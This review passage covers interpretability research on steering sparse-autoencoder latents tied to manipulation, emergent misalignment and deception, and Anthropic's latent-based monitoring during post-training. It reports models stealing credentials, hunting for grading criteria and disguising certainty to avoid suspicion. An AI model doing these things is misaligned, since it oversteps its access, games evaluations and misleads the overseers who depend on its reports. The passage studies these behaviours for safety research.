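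In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) examined whether steering Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changes some harmful behaviours and not others. They had the model respond to 140 personality-test items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and chose three latents that best separated the two sets of responses. Steering with all three raised the model's average score on 12 everyday situations from 1.38 to 2.15, where 5 is the most antisocial choice. The model became more willing to exploit colleagues and take credit for their work, but its answers to the two questions about deception stayed at 1.

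Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms. The two deception questions give this some support because their answers can change. A prompt telling the model to be Machiavellian raised the average to 4.83, and the average could not have exceeded 4.33 if both answers had stayed at 1. A separate deception game adds little evidence because even that prompt did not change the model's choices.

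Two other results suggest that steering latents may not control behaviour as intended. Steering away from the three latents, which should have made the model kinder, doubled the share of moral dilemmas in which it endorsed harm for little benefit, from 20% to 40%. Berg and Lulla also steered with three latents chosen for their labels, such as "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts". This changed how the model described itself but had no measurable effect on its choices in the 12 situations.

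Stronger steering can reverse an effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model searching a computer's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. Steering away from a latent for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and the model continued the task by ordinary means. Steering towards the latent also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other cases, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering led to refusals.

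Anthropic thinks such latents represent both an act and the idea that it is wrong, which would make them merged latents. The same results could come from a latent that represents only the risky act, if later layers respond to a strong signal by refusing. Either way, a researcher who steered only towards the latent would wrongly conclude that it protects against credential theft.

### Whether misaligned models rely on the latent

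Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they steered the misaligned models away from latent #10. This almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal advice. Other latents may contribute more in the legal model, or the limit on incoherence may have kept the steering too weak.

Because steering can push activations past their normal range, a better test would hold the latent at the value it had on the same text before fine-tuning. If misalignment then fell from 40% to 30%, the rise in the latent's activation would account for about a quarter of the misalignment. The ablations in Llama and Qwen are closer to this test because they removed only what the latents had added. They support the view that misaligned models rely partly on such latents.

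If steering with a latent removes harmful behaviour, that is only limited evidence that a change in the latent caused the behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest fires on instructional writing and, in chats, on the token that marks the start of the assistant's message. Steering towards this "assistant persona" latent reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. But steering the original model away from assistant latents like this one often had little effect.

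OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. This is plausible, but losing the assistant latents could contribute more to misalignment than the weak effect of suppressing one in the original model suggests. The assistant latents may be redundant, so the others could compensate when one is suppressed, but fine-tuning may suppress them all.

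Another of the ten latents that best restored good behaviour responds to sad news, such as death notices. It probably helped because a sombre tone is hard to combine with cartoonish villainy, not because the models had become malicious by losing a sense of grief. Similarly, Wang and colleagues almost completely realigned the insecure-code model by briefly training it on correct health advice, although its misalignment had nothing to do with health.

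### Latent attribution and the "provocative" latent

Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning requires two closely related models, and it can miss latents that matter but change little. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with completions from one model. For a prompt and a completion, they estimated how much each latent's direction had contributed:

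$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the completion. The loss is lower when the model assigns the completion a higher probability. A positive $\delta$ means that, to first order, resetting the activation along $d_i$ to its average would make the completion less likely.

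They averaged this over the prompt's tokens, did the same for a good completion of the same prompt, and subtracted. The prompt's activations are identical in both cases, so the difference at each token is

$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where the prime marks the good completion. This design removes one kind of confounding, because the bad completions cannot come from more political prompts than the good ones do. It does not remove other differences between the completions, such as tone.

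The formula also uses the activation vector's projection on $d_i$ instead of the latent's own activation. This helps with absorption, since a general latent can receive attribution even when a more specific one has fired in its place. But it also gives attribution to uninvolved latents whose directions overlap with that of an active latent. If two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and only one latent is active, at 10, that activity adds 5 to the projection on the other.

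The first test used a model that had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two. The second test used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both tests, steering with the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour more, on average, than steering with the 100 latents whose activation differed most from an aligned model's.

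The same latent ranked first in both tests. It was also the strongest latent for steering an aligned model towards either behaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. With about two million latents, such agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. The tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "EVERYTHING" and "utterly", and steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory text. But the texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and someone who labelled it from those alone might have called it "politics". It is a real counterpart to the mixed "hostility" latent from the forum example. The angry parking note and the calm tax post would help test it too.

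The latent's effect on both behaviours has at least three possible explanations. The model may have one internal state, something like a readiness to provoke, that leads to malice in some conversations and excessive agreement in others. Or the latent may mix several concepts, with one causing malice and another causing validation. Steering along each component individually would then separate the two effects, as in the example of the merged animal and dog latent.

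The latent may instead make text more extreme, turning ruthless advice into advocacy of violence and mild agreement into gushing praise. Most of the tokens closest to the latent's direction express intensity more than malice or agreement, which fits this explanation best. It would be easy to test on prompts where the model would normally disagree with the user, since steering should then make it disagree more harshly. If the model started to agree instead, the latent would have to involve more than intensity.

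A push towards extreme text is not necessarily an artifact of strong steering, because the latent also ranked highest in the attribution scores, which use the model's natural activations. Intensity may well have contributed to the original bad completions. But if the bad completions were also more emphatic than the good ones, the latent could explain their tone without explaining why the model was malicious. Pairs with matched tone, such as a calm malicious answer and a calm harmless one, would help separate tone from malice.

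### Latents in model audits

Anthropic has used latents in several of its system cards, which are its reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests in which researchers suppressed representations of being under evaluation to see whether the model would behave worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that latents related to evaluation, including one for "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists latents among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

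With Mythos Preview, the company monitored latents on a large scale for the first time. Its researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and sampled transcripts throughout post-training. They flagged a transcript if a latent's maximum activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Thresholds like this produce many false alarms. With 50 independent latents, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one. A pipeline based on Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts, removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and picked out those with notable or concerning behaviour. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

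Researchers have found specific latents active during problematic behaviour. In one case, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while a model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score, which it eventually found. In a separate investigation, an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, but latents for cheating and for avoiding suspicion fired afterwards, as it widened its margin of error to look less certain.

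In both cases, the transcript is enough to confirm that the model did something wrong, without evidence from the latents. People used the latents to find the right place to look, or to add a plausible account of what the model was representing at the time.

The researchers had more trouble explaining how bad behaviour developed over the whole of post-training. They found no clear correlation between the effect of steering a latent and the change in its activation. The effects of individual latents also often changed during training. A text search of the training data was sometimes more useful because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

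This contrasts with the neat results for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had warned that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what behaviour to look for, could measure it reliably, and were comparing models separated only by a brief, narrow period of training.

### What each kind of evidence licenses

A latent can serve as an alarm for harmful behaviour without causing it, as long as the two continue to occur together reliably in the texts being monitored. When harm is rare, most of the transcripts flagged by even a good alarm can be harmless. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful and the alarm flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of the others, only about one flagged transcript in twelve is harmful. The alarm is still good enough for deciding which transcripts to read first, but a flag is not enough to conclude that a model is deceptive.

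Wang and colleagues propose using latent #10 as part of an early warning system. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misalignment did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But these figures come from separate models trained on different mixtures, so they do not show that any of the models with 5% bad data, which scored 0% for misalignment, later became misaligned. A rise in #10's activation would be a good reason to inspect the data, but it is weaker evidence that the model is about to become misaligned.

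Developers who want to correct a model's behaviour by steering a latent need evidence from interventions. They should test the latent on prompts that they did not use to choose it, steer in both directions and at several strengths, check other behaviours for side effects, and repeat the tests after further training. They don't need to know exactly what the latent represents or whether it caused the problem. Even the sad-news latent could be useful if its side effects were acceptable. The assistant latent has the best published results for emergent misalignment, since steering it removed nearly all the misalignment and left the answers coherent.

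A causal explanation needs all four premises. For latent #10, the evidence supports the limited explanation that a direction associated with immoral characters contributes to misalignment in these versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's statement that the latent "plays a causal role" is fair. OpenAI also suggests that emergent misalignment works by strengthening a misaligned persona. This is plausible but less certain, because it also depends on whether the label is right and how much the unsteered models rely on the latent. For the "provocative" latent, the evidence of control is strong, but it is still unclear what concept the latent represents.

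A correct explanation of harmful behaviour can sound more sinister than the mechanism it describes. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a hypothetical machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of cases it trades and does not admit it, although nothing in the machine favours misleading anyone. To look for a mechanism that does favour misleading people, Shkolnikov compares false denials that protect a gain with false confessions that bring no benefit.

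Researchers could use the same comparison to test a "deception" latent. If ablating it reduced both kinds of falsehood equally, the latent would probably have more to do with inaccuracy than with deception. If ablation mainly reduced the profitable denials, that would be evidence that the latent is part of a deceptive mechanism. It would not show that the model had developed its own aim to deceive, because the strategy could have come from the prompt or the training data.
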